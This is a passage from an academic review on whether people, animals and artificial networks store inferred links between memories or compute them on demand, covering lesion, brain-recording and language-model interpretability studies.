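Hart and colleagues also inhibited the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while rats learned that A preceded B. Afterwards, the 22 control rats responded more to A than to a comparison cue, but the 21 inhibited rats did not. The evidence for a difference between the groups was modest (p = 0.04). Both groups learned normally that B meant food.

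This does not show when the rats linked A to food. Inhibition during the first stage probably prevented them from learning that A went with B, and without that premise they would fail whether they normally make the link in training or at the test. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations* reports that inactivating the same region later, once one cue of a pair predicts food, also stops animals from using what they have learned about the pair. The area may therefore help animals both learn a premise and use it. Blocking it in the middle stage, while the rats learn about B and food, would be a better test of when they make the link.

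Pinho and colleagues did include the middle stage, the light–shock sessions. They quieted excitatory neurons in the upper (dorsal) part of the hippocampus in male mice. Quieting these neurons while the light and tone occurred together abolished later fear of the tone, but quieting them before the light–shock sessions or before the test did not. The neurons seem necessary for learning that the light and tone go together, but not for linking the tone to the shock, whenever that happens. This is some evidence against theories in which the hippocampus links the tone to the shock, although other parts of the hippocampus may have been enough to do so.

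In sensory preconditioning, fear of the light shows that the animal remembers the shock, but nothing in its behaviour directly shows that it remembers the sound with the light. Experiments on other kinds of memory suggest that recalling a memory can make it vulnerable again for a few hours, although researchers usually assume that a memory from a previous day is safe from a drug. If the light reminded Wong and colleagues' rats of the sound, the drug could have damaged a premise of the inference, the memory of the sound with the light, instead of preventing a new link between the sound and the shock.

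An animal or a person could also have both a stored link and the ability to compute it. Suppose each works 90% of the time, independently of the other, and either is enough for the right answer. Together they succeed 99% of the time, and removing one lowers this only to 90%. A researcher might block learning in one group and retrieval in another, find little effect in either, and wrongly conclude that neither mechanism matters. To see their combined contribution, the researcher would have to remove both in the same group.

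Also, no single brain region is needed for every version of the task. In *Excitotoxic lesions of the perirhinal cortex leave intact rats’ gustatory sensory preconditioning*, Robinson, Jones and Whitt (2021) gave rats mixtures of flavours and then paired one of the flavours with illness. Rats with perirhinal lesions avoided the flavour it had been mixed with as much as other rats did. The researchers concluded that different procedures engage different mechanisms. A block that fails to disrupt inference is therefore little evidence of when the link forms, unless the same block disrupts inference at another time.

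### Stimulating the brain in people

In *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026) passed a weak electric current through people's scalps for 20 minutes, since researchers cannot infuse drugs into the brains of healthy volunteers. People then read 60 obscure facts. These formed 30 hidden pairs, such as "Apple seeds are called pips" and "Cyanide is found in pips", with two to four other facts between the two halves of each pair. After a break of five to ten minutes, people had to complete statements such as "Apple seeds contain cyanide".

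In one experiment the current targeted the left angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain that helps to combine meanings. On average, the 25 people who received stimulation got 15.0 of the 30 inferences right, and the 28 who received sham stimulation got 12.4 (p = 0.18). Another experiment targeted an area of the left prefrontal cortex involved in selecting relevant knowledge, and the averages were 15.6 with stimulation and 14.4 with sham (p = 0.54). Neither difference is significant, but the first experiment does not rule out an effect, because its result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one answer to a gain of six or seven.

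Even a clear improvement would not have shown when people made the link. People received the stimulation before learning the facts, but its after-effects could have lasted into the test, and no group received it only before the test. It might also have helped people remember the individual facts, which the procedure did not test separately.

In the first experiment, people who said they had noticed related facts scored 16.3, compared with 11.5 for those who did not. Perhaps noticing the pairs while reading helped people to link them. But the researchers asked about this after the test, and someone who had just inferred many answers would have good reason to say that the facts were related.

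### A design with both timings

A study that could locate the link would need roughly these steps:

1. Teach both premises, and include a control group that meets the same items without the pairings, to rule out a general tendency to respond.
2. In a single experiment, assign participants at random to no block, a block while they learn the second premise, a block at the inference test only, or a block at both times. Use the same region and dose, and let the effect wear off between stages.
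3. Give the inference trials first and analyse the first one separately. Then test both premises without the block. In sensory preconditioning, where the sound–light memory has no outward sign, pair the light with the shock again without the drug and retest the sound. If the fear returns, the sound–light memory survived.
4. In further groups without a block, change the middle premise after learning, check that participants have learned the change, and repeat the inference trials.

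If only the block during learning lowers inference, and participants still remember both premises, they probably stored the link during learning. If only the block at the test lowers it, they may have been computing the answer or retrieving a stored one. The groups with the changed premise help to decide between these, because participants who know the new premise but keep giving the old answer must have stored it.

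## Can brain recordings show the representation itself?

Recording the brain leaves a person's memories largely undisturbed, unlike giving a drug or making a lesion. In principle, it could also show whether the memories of coffee and cherries overlap before anyone asks the person how the two are connected.

### What the recordings measure

Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of several seconds. It measures these changes in small blocks of the brain called voxels, and as Taylor and colleagues point out, even a "high-resolution" voxel contains thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks them millisecond by millisecond but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise.

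A region's overall activity reveals little about which memory someone is using, so researchers also compare patterns of activity. In representational similarity analysis of MRI data, each item's pattern is a list of numbers, one per voxel, and the similarity of two items is the correlation between their lists. For example, if coffee produces activity of 3, 1, 2 and 0 in four voxels, and cherries produce 1, 2, 0 and 3 before learning and 2, 1, 3 and 0 afterwards, the correlation rises from −0.8 to 0.8, although average activity stays the same. A researcher could take the rise as a sign that learning had linked the two, but two memories can occupy the same voxels without sharing any neurons.

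Another method trains a classifier, a program that recognises which item a pattern belongs to. In *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI*, Chadwick, Hassabis and Maguire (2011) scanned people while they recalled four heavily overlapping films of everyday events. Hippocampal patterns differed from film to film, while those in neighbouring regions did not, and the researchers concluded that the hippocampus keeps such memories separate. Yet the hippocampal patterns also contained information about settings that different films shared. A classifier succeeds whenever patterns differ reliably in some respect, so the patterns it distinguishes may still overlap a good deal.

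### Activity while people learn

The learner can first link the cherries to coffee while studying the blanket with cherries. *The hippocampus and memory integration* explains that researchers looking for integrative encoding therefore concentrate on brain activity during this second pair.

Shohamy and Wagner's acquired equivalence experiment, published in 2008 as *Integrating Memories in the Human Brain*, is the best-known case for links formed during learning. They scanned 24 students, according to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research. Changes in hippocampal activity during learning predicted how well a student would later generalise, as did changes in a midbrain area that releases dopamine, and the changes in the two regions were correlated. Hippocampal activity during the test was unrelated to generalisation. Shohamy and Wagner took these results, along with fast answers that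 later experiments have failed to reproduce, as evidence that good generalisers only had to recall a link they had already made.

Activity during learning could instead reflect how firmly students learn the pairs, since those who learn them more firmly will be better at combining them at test. Shohamy and Wagner found that this activity did not predict memory for the taught pairs, but that does not rule this out. As in the REMERGE explanation of overnight improvement, slightly stronger pair memories could improve inference without a visible gain on the pairs. The sample was also only 24 people, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, and a moderate relationship in the test phase could easily have gone undetected.

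Zeithamova and colleagues (2012) tested more directly whether new learning brings the older memory to mind, as integrative encoding requires. They measured activity in areas of the cortex that respond differently to different kinds of content. If A is a face, for example, and B and C are objects, a face-like pattern while someone studies B with C suggests that A has come to mind. According to *Interactions between Memory and New Learning*, the more strongly people reinstated the older memory during new learning, the more their later answers showed integration.

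This is good evidence that reminders happen during learning and that they matter, but weaker evidence of what people store as a result. Someone who thinks of A while studying B with C also gets extra practice at A–B, which would help them chain the two pairs at test. In Ritvo and colleagues' model, a moderate reminder makes two memories less alike. Liu (2025) also concludes, in a doctoral thesis based on EEG experiments (*Temporal Dynamics of Memory Integration Processes*), that reinstating an old memory during new learning can affect people differently.

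The amount of hippocampal activity also doesn't show whether a representation is generalised. Zeithamova and colleagues found that hippocampal activity fell as memories became integrated, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose. But in Shohamy and Wagner's experiment, people who generalised well showed a lot of hippocampal activity during learning.

### Activity when the question comes

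Recordings from the entorhinal cortex could test for the loop in REMERGE. Signals enter the hippocampus from the superficial layers of this region and return to its deep layers. If the loop exists, information that someone has just retrieved should also appear in the superficial layers.

Koster, Chadwick and colleagues found in *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes* (2018) that retrieved information appeared in the superficial layers, and that coupling between the deep and superficial layers seemed to drive it there. People with stronger coupling were also better at inference. Distinguishing the layers requires a very powerful scanner, and the researchers scanned 26 people with a 7-tesla magnet, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

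The result supports recurrence, the part of REMERGE that earlier models of the hippocampus mostly lacked. But someone who recalls a joined A–B–C memory may also send it through the same loop, and integrative encoding could use the loop during study. Evidence of recurrence therefore shows that on-demand integration is possible, but not that people rely on it for a given answer.

Scans taken at test are also ambiguous, because any object pattern that seeing coffee reactivates could be that of the blanket or the cherries. The experiment in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* separated the two by giving several middle cues the same outcome, so a pattern specific to one middle cue could not represent the outcome. When people made an inference, the hippocampus represented the middle cue. The researchers found no sign of the inferred outcome or its value there,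 and concluded that people recalled the sequence "on-the-fly".

Someone with a joined memory might recall the blanket too, but the cherries should then come to mind with it. The missing outcome is therefore the more informative half of the result, although MRI can miss a weak signal. The researchers also suggest that other regions may use hippocampal output to reinstate the outcome. Mice seem to build some links while resting. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* cites recordings in which their hippocampal neurons for the first and last items fired together, forming a shortcut past the item in between.

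*Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, a study of sensory preconditioning, found that coupling between the two regions was stronger when people made an inference at test, and that stronger coupling was associated with faster responses. This fits a process that brings separate facts together when they are needed, but retrieving a link that had already formed could require the same coupling.

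### Linked and separated patterns in one brain

Schlichting, Mumford and Preston (2015) looked at the memories themselves in *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus*. They scanned 26 people viewing objects one at a time, before and after learning overlapping pairs (AB and BC). The objects stayed the same, so any change in how similar the brain activity was for A and C had to come from learning or the passage of time. To account for time, they compared this change with the change for objects from different triplets.

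| Region | A and C after blocked training | A and C after alternating training |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the right hippocampus | Less alike | Less alike |
| Front of the right hippocampus | More alike | Less alike |
| Front of the left hippocampus | More alike, but not significantly (p = 0.08) | Less alike |
| Medial prefrontal cortex, front part | Less alike | Less alike |
| Medial prefrontal cortex, middle part | More alike | More alike |
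| Medial prefrontal cortex, rear part | More alike | Less alike |

One person's brain can therefore contain both kinds of pattern for the same objects. If people had relied on the overlap at the front of the hippocampus, alternating training should have made their inferences worse, but it did not. Schlichting and colleagues accept that either kind of pattern could support correct inference, because people could read the answer directly from one and reach it by recombination with the other. They analysed only triplets for which people had made the correct inference, so their main comparisons cannot show whether overlap made success more likely.

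Patterns that become less alike can also be a trace of the relation between two memories. If the brain had stored the two pairs independently, the patterns for A and C should have stayed about as alike as those for two unrelated objects. Instead they became less alike than that, so some process must have treated A and C as competitors.

The greater problem is how to interpret "more alike". Singh and Schapiro warn that REMERGE's spreading activation can closely mimic integration in the MRI signal. When coffee appears alone on the screen after learning, it may remind people of the blanket, which may remind them of cherries. Cherries may likewise remind them of coffee through the blanket.

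Suppose a region has 100 units, each standing for one object. Before learning, coffee and cherries each activate only their own unit, so the correlation between their patterns is close to zero. After learning, coffee activates its own unit fully, the blanket's at half strength and the cherries' at a quarter. Cherries activate their own unit fully, the blanket's at half strength and coffee's at a quarter. The correlation is now 0.56, although no unit stands for the triplet and nobody has stored a direct link between coffee and cherries. If people had instead stored a joined memory, with its own unit that both objects activate fully, the correlation would be 0.49. Because the MRI signal builds up over several seconds, it is also very hard to tell whether coffee activated a link to cherries at once or brought them to mind half a second later.

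Measuring hippocampal subfields separately helps a little. Singh and Schapiro review a study in which indirectly related items became more alike in CA1 and less alike in the dentate gyrus and CA3. This pattern matches the two routes in C-HORSE. But CA1 also receives whatever CA3 retrieves, so chained memories could produce overlap there as well.

### Following the pattern through time

EEG is fast enough to show when a pattern appears. Liu, Johansson and Bramão (2026), in *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations*, recorded EEG from 36 people who watched short films made with the computer game The Sims. In 24 of the films, character A met character B. In 24 later films, a new character, C, met B. Another 24 control films showed two new characters. Participants saw each film five times.

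Each later film introduced its characters in turn. Liu and colleagues compared brain activity at every moment of these films with activity during the scene in which A and B had interacted. They used two baselines, the control films and B–C films paired with other A–B films. The second baseline controls for the possibility that any familiar character makes people search their memory in general.

| Time in the film | On the screen | Similarity to the matching A–B scene | Relation to later memory |
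|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | C alone | Higher at 1.0 s | None found |
| 2–5 seconds | C in a setting | Higher at 2.8 and 3.7 s | Similarity at 2.8 s higher when the A–C inference was right; at 3.7 s higher when source memory was wrong |
| 5–6 seconds | Blank, with a cross | Lower at 5.1 s, but only against the control films | Not tested |
| 6–8 seconds | B alone | Lower at 7.4 s | Dissimilarity greater when source memory was right |
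| 8–13 seconds | B and C together | No reliable difference | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the brain forms both an integrated and a separate record of the same event, and that each serves a different purpose. Similarity and dissimilarity were not significantly correlated from trial to trial, so they found no sign of a trade-off between the two. The behavioural results are consistent with this, since people who answered an A–C question correctly were also more likely to know that A and C had never appeared together. On this view, integration loses some detail, but the separate record makes up for the loss.

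The effects are tiny. Similarity rose by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and correct inference accounts for roughly 0.2% of the variation in similarity. Small effects are normal in single-trial EEG and can still be real. The evidence linking similarity at 2.8 seconds to inference is reasonably strong, with a Bayes factor of about 15. The two results on source memory had Bayes factors of about 5 and 9.

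The meaning of the similarity is less certain, because the A–B scene used for comparison contains B. Liu and colleagues left out the first viewing of each B–C film because nobody could yet know whom C would meet. From the second viewing on, people who saw C could expect B, and this expectation alone might make their brain activity resemble the activity for a scene with B in it. The expectation would also predict success at inference, because anyone going from A to C through B has to remember that B and C belong together. A match with the part of the A–B film that shows only A would be better evidence of a link. Liu and colleagues report comparisons with the other parts in a supplement but base their argument on the scene with both characters, because it contains the whole event.

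The timing doesn't exclude chaining either. By 2.8 seconds, C had been on the screen long enough for someone to think of B and then of A. The similarity at one second would have been harder to explain by chaining, but it did not predict inference. If people did chain the memories while watching, they may also have stored the result, which would be integrative encoding.

### Signals of prototypes and examples

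The same question arises in category learning, where exemplar and prototype models often predict people's choices about equally well. Researchers can also test these models against brain activity. After fitting a model to a person's choices, they calculate the total similarity between the item on each trial and everything the model has stored. They then look for brain regions where activity rises and falls with this total.

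The four-feature animals show why this can work when choices can't decide. With the settings that made both models choose alike, their totals are still quite different:

| | Unseen prototype (1111) | Studied animal (1110) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right choice, either model | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Total similarity to two stored prototypes | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| Total similarity to eight stored examples | 5.25 | 5.25 |

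A region that tracks similarity to stored prototypes should respond about 50% more strongly to the unseen prototype, while one that tracks similarity to stored examples should respond equally to both.

Laboratories using such methods have reached different answers. In 2013, Michael Mack and colleagues found that patterns of brain activity during category decisions matched the exemplar model better than the prototype model, although both predicted the decisions well. In 2018, Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found the opposite with cartoon animals. Nearly three-quarters of their participants categorised the animals as the prototype model predicted. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) and the front of the hippocampus tracked how similar the animals were to the prototypes. They found no significant exemplar signal.

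The categories may explain the difference. Taylor and colleagues note that people extract a central tendency more easily when the members of a category closely resemble one another, as Bowman and Zeithamova's animals did. In 2020, Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova designed a task to encourage both kinds of memory and tested people repeatedly during learning. The interim tests showed prototype signals in the same two regions and exemplar signals in the lateral parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. Only the prototype signals remained at the final test, so scanning that test alone would have missed the exemplar signals.

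All of this assumes that activity in a region reflects similarity to what the person has stored, but it could reflect confidence instead. Under either model, people are more confident about the unseen prototype than about the studied animal (0.92 against 0.77), so a region that tracks confidence would be more active for the prototype even in someone who remembers only examples. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often rises with confidence in other tasks. Anderson's point about imagery applies here too, because a recording tests a theory of memory together with an assumption about how memory affects the signal. To separate similarity from confidence, researchers could compare items that people classify with equal confidence but that lie at different distances from the prototype.

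### The first encounter

In most experiments, participants answer each inference question several times, and researchers average the recordings to reduce noise. Experiments on monkeys by Xiaochuan Pan and colleagues show that this averaging can be badly misleading. *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Tanaka, Pan and colleagues, 2015) reviews the experiments.

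The monkeys learned two sequences of pictures, A1–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2, and also learned to match 924 new pictures with either B1 or B2. At the start of each block of trials, the researchers showed them that C1 now brought a large drink of water and C2 a small one, or the reverse. A sequence then began with a new picture. To predict the reward, the monkey had to link the new picture to B, B to C, and C to the amount of water. The monkeys made fewer mistakes when the reward was large, even the first time a new picture appeared, so they had evidently worked out how much water to expect.

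The researchers recorded single neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobes, and in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward. Prefrontal neurons distinguished large from small rewards the first time a new picture appeared. Striatal neurons did so only from the second appearance, once the monkey had experienced the reward.

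A researcher who averaged over six appearances would find five-sixths of the full signal in the striatum and might attribute the inference to it. Averaging can also hide a real effect. If the hippocampus showed extra activity only the first time a question came up, the average over six trials would contain a sixth of the effect. If most of the noise varied from trial to trial, a study that averaged would need about six times as many participants to detect the effect as one that analysed only first trials. Taylor and colleagues give this warning about studies that repeat their inference questions, including Shohamy and Wagner's. The absence of extra hippocampal activity at Shohamy and Wagner's test is therefore weak evidence that people had nothing left to work out.

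A correct prediction on the first trial does not always show inference. Striatal neurons predicted the right reward for the old pictures A1 and A2 from the first trial of each block, but only two arrangements of rewards were possible, and the monkeys had met both many times. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the animals could have memorised that A1 brings a large reward whenever C1 does. The difference between the two areas appeared only with new pictures, for which the monkeys could have no such memory.

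After a monkey had experienced the reward for one new picture of a pair, its striatal neurons responded correctly to the other picture on its first appearance, as if the two pictures had to have opposite rewards. Because of this shortcut, a response on an item's first trial may draw on experience with its partner, even though the monkey has no direct experience with the item itself.

### Whether the answer depends on the activity

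The monkeys' behaviour reflected the inferred reward before striatal neurons did, so the signal in the striatum cannot have been necessary for that first inference. It may have helped with later inferences, or it may have reflected a result that another region had produced. Recordings alone rarely distinguish these possibilities. Berens and Bird found an ordered code for a ranking even in people who could not use the ranking to answer. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* cites experiments in which hippocampal activity rose as people learned a ranking by trial and error but was unrelated to how well they made inferences from it.

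Liu and colleagues linked a pattern to behaviour trial by trial within the same person, which makes it more plausible that the pattern matters than a correlation across 24 people would. But the link could still come from differences between events, since a vivid film may produce both a clearer pattern and a better memory of each pair than a dull one.

| Measurement | What it helps to exclude | What could still explain the result |
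|---|---|---|
| Scan single items before and after learning, ahead of any inference question | Resemblance between the items themselves; answers stored during the test | Reminders that spread from A to C while A is on the screen |
| Use EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, to follow the pattern through time | Chaining that takes several hundred milliseconds | Fast chaining; uncertainty about where the signal comes from |
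| Test for the patterns of B and C separately | Mistaking the middle item for the inferred one | A joined memory in which one item is harder to detect |
| Analyse only the first inference trial, with new items | Answers remembered from earlier trials | Answers worked out during study or rest |
| Compare successful and failed inferences in one person, for pairs remembered equally well | Patterns unrelated to the answer; differences in memory for the premises | A third factor, such as attention, that affects both |
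| Silence the region at a chosen time | Activity that plays no part in the answer | Damage to a premise |

The time course is the most promising of these for distinguishing a stored link from on-demand integration. Singh and Schapiro recommend combining pattern analysis with EEG, MEG and electrodes inside the skull to find out whether signs of integration are lasting changes in a memory or brief recombinations. If A brings up the pattern of C as early as that of B, people are unlikely to be going through B to reach C. If C consistently follows B, and the delay between them on a trial predicts how long the person takes to answer, chaining is the better explanation. This test requires classifiers that can identify a single remembered object within a few tens of milliseconds, from signals that differed by about 0.01 in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

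## Does the problem disappear in artificial networks, where the mechanism can be inspected?

Brain scans are blurry, and a drug or lesion can affect more of the brain than the experimenter intended. Artificial neural networks allow cleaner experiments. Researchers can read the activity of every unit, change it, run the same question again and see whether the answer changes. If they train the network themselves, they also know all of its training data. They can therefore guess at a mechanism from the network's correct answers and then check the guess by looking inside.

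### Systematic answers and systematic representations

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this *systematicity*, and argued that people have it because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts. Researchers who test neural networks often cite this claim about representations, but according to Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, their tests mostly measure whether a network responds correctly to new combinations. Vegner and colleagues call this behavioural systematicity, and it is what a generalisation judgement shows.

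A network can pass a generalisation test without reusable parts. In the SCAN benchmark, networks translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the designers randomly withheld up to 99% of the commands from training. Vegner and colleagues point out that even with 98% withheld, every test command without an "and" appeared in training about eight times as part of a longer command. Other researchers showed that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN.

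Failure can mislead too. On another benchmark, COGS, networks turn sentences into logical formulas. They did badly on new sentence structures, but much better after researchers tidied up the notation of the formulas without changing their meaning. Vegner and colleagues conclude that a valid test must require the ability in question, and that even then researchers need to look inside the network to learn how it succeeded or why it failed.

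### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do when 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. They used 59 numbers instead of 12. All the networks they looked inside gave correct answers, and most had arranged the numbers in circles.

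One method, which other researchers had already described, is to add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, or 30 after a full turn, and 1 is at 30 degrees. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock. They also described a second method, the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on. The two methods give each possible answer c a different score:

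Clock score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

Pizza score = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × Clock score

For the right answer, the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

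The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the numbers are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre. The networks made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 100% with all of them. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. A network with a different design was equally accurate but behaved much more like the Clock.

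Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and came to a different conclusion. In the first layer after the inputs meet, activity in both networks formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. They also trained hundreds of new networks, found the two designs almost indistinguishable, and concluded that the Clock does not occur naturally. The same group had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

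Only the design that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a different representation, a torus (the surface of a doughnut). A torus keeps both numbers, whereas a disc can lose them. For example, on the 12-hour disc, 10 + 4 and 7 + 1 both end up at the centre, although their answers are 2 and 8.

Accuracy does not show which algorithm a network uses. But even two teams with access to every connection in the same networks disagreed about whether those networks used the same algorithm, partly because the teams described the networks at different levels of detail. A narrower question, such as whether a layer keeps the two input numbers separate, is easier to settle.

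### Combining two facts

Language models can be tested on a task that closely resembles learning A–B and B–C and then answering A–C. A model may learn from its training text who directed a film and when that director was born. Researchers then ask for the birth year of the film's director and make the model answer without writing out any steps. The model might first retrieve the director, who corresponds to B, and then the year. Or the training text might have mentioned the year alongside the film, so the model only has to recall it.

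*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out recall by teaching models invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was real. More recent models can often combine real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three.

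Whether a model can combine facts depends on whether they are in its prompt or its memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large models on chains of facts whose ends had no direct link in the Wikidata database. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names, the models combined two of them every time. From memory, they did so only 37 to 64% of the time, although they had answered a question about each fact correctly. Like some of Banino and colleagues' participants, they seemed to remember both facts but fail to combine them.

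The most direct way to find out whether a model uses the middle item is to change it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers did this with their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced its activity from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only been recalling a stored link between Dallas and Austin, the change should have made no difference.

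Language models don't always go through the middle item. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for it in each of the successive layers that process a question. When a small version of Meta's Llama 3 correctly translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear. A second method of reading the layers supported this distinction, as did experiments that altered them. Differences in how strongly the middle item appeared explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. A single model can therefore reach correct answers in both ways, and its score gives little indication of which it used.

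### Replacing the middle item

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed one of the premises by training models on sentences stating a new fact, for example that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. Afterwards the models stated the new fact correctly 97 to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered questions such as who was the head of state of that person's country only about 30% of the time. With their original facts, they had answered such questions correctly 51 to 55% of the time.

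Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the words describing the middle item ("the country she is a citizen of"). The replacement was the original model's internal state as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5, on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions.

| Model | Internal state at the middle item | Combined questions answered correctly |
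|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | Unchanged | 51% |
| After training on the new facts | Unchanged | 21–28% |
| After training on the new facts | Replaced with the new item | 54–55% |
| After training on the new facts | Replaced with the old item or an unrelated one | 20% at most |

Shi also ran the reverse intervention, on models whose different training had given the middle item the right internal state. These models answered 51 to 53% of the combined questions correctly, and putting the old item back reduced this to between 12 and 31%. The two interventions are strong evidence that the models assemble many of these answers when asked, and that the second step depends on the state of the middle item.

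Work on artificial networks also exposes a weakness in a test that looks convincing in people and animals. Someone who has learned that a premise has changed, but still gives the old combined answer, seems to have stored that answer. Shi's models could also state the new fact and still name the head of state of the old country, yet they were working out the answer through the middle item, the country. Training had changed their answer when asked for the country, but had barely changed the internal state that the second step used. A person might likewise recite a new fact and still reason from the old one.

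### How the ability develops

Researchers can also follow a network from the start of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, taught a transformer thousands of invented facts and some of their combinations. It soon answered the trained combinations almost perfectly. At that stage, replacing the middle item's internal state with its state from a different fact usually spoiled the answer. Later in training, the swap usually left the answer unchanged, and accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. Accuracy on the trained combinations had hardly changed, although the network had moved from memorising them to using a representation of the middle item that worked across contexts.

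Even then, the network could only combine facts if the second fact had already served as the second step of some trained combination. The researchers' explanation is that the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second. But when the network learns a fact outside any combination, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into an answer. The network did much better when the researchers passed its input through the same layers twice, so that both steps could use the same stored facts. REMERGE, the model of the hippocampus, also feeds what it has retrieved back in as input.

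A looped transformer can still fail to generalise. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested networks on questions whose middle items had already been middle items in training and on questions whose middle items had not. Only questions with new middle items rule out stored answers, and an ordinary looped transformer got no more than 1.2% of these right, perhaps because its training included fewer combinations. Zhang and Chen then built networks that pass the middle item to the second loop in the form it would have as an input word. When they trained these networks to predict only the answer, two of the three versions became almost perfect on questions with new middle items.

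When Zhang and Chen trained the networks to predict every word, as language models do, the best version reached an average peak of 78% and then declined. By the end of training, its accuracy ranged from 14 to 86% across runs. It still recalled both facts during the decline, but the second step no longer worked properly. This behavioural test does separate two mechanisms, because Zhang and Chen controlled what the networks had learned far more closely than anyone can control what a human participant already knows.

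The order in which items become readable across a network's layers can be misleading about how it reaches an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Layer-Order Inversion*) decoded the items in chains of up to four facts. If a model works through a chain one step at a time, the first middle item should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. This happened in two-fact questions. In four-fact questions, however, the final answer in Llama 3 became readable at around layer 4 on average, and the first middle item at around layer 6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The same could happen in the brain, so an early trace of C in an EEG recording might be a rough guess instead of a stored A–C link.

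### Rules and examples

The dispute over exemplar models also has a counterpart in networks. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a test called partial exposure in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021). Suppose a learner sees a red circle called a "dax", and a blue square and a blue circle both called "feps", and then has to name a red square. A learner looking for a rule will notice that feps come in both shapes, conclude that colour decides the name, and say "dax". A learner that only counts shared features will be undecided, because the red square shares one feature with the dax and one with the blue square.

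In the context model with s at 0.3, the probability of "dax" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.09) = 0.43. It rises to 0.90 in an exemplar model that attends mostly to colour, where a mismatch in colour multiplies similarity by 0.05 and a mismatch in shape by 0.9. The test therefore detects rule-like behaviour, but the learner could still be comparing the new case with stored examples.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues applied this kind of test to transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022). They compared how the networks generalised from information stored in their weights during training and from information given in the prompt. Transformers trained on artificial stimuli generalised more by rule from their training and mostly by example from the prompt. Those trained on natural language also generalised by rule from the prompt, and larger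 ones did so more. Artificial training data with a similar rule-like structure had the same effect, so a network's earlier training can determine how it generalises from new information.

Later work suggests that memorised cases remain important. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that very small transformers memorised whatever the researchers supplied in the prompt, as Chan and colleagues' result would predict. It also describes a 2024 test in which researchers withheld a whole region of an arithmetic table from training, and transformers about the size of GPT-2 seemed to reason from similar cases. Withholding sums at random would be a weaker test, because most of the withheld sums would have neighbours in the training set.

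A network can also change strategy during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared a network's predictions with those of ideal predictors, some based only on the general kind of sequence and others on the exact set of processes that had generated the training data. When the number of processes was moderate, the network generalised for a while and then drifted towards memorising.

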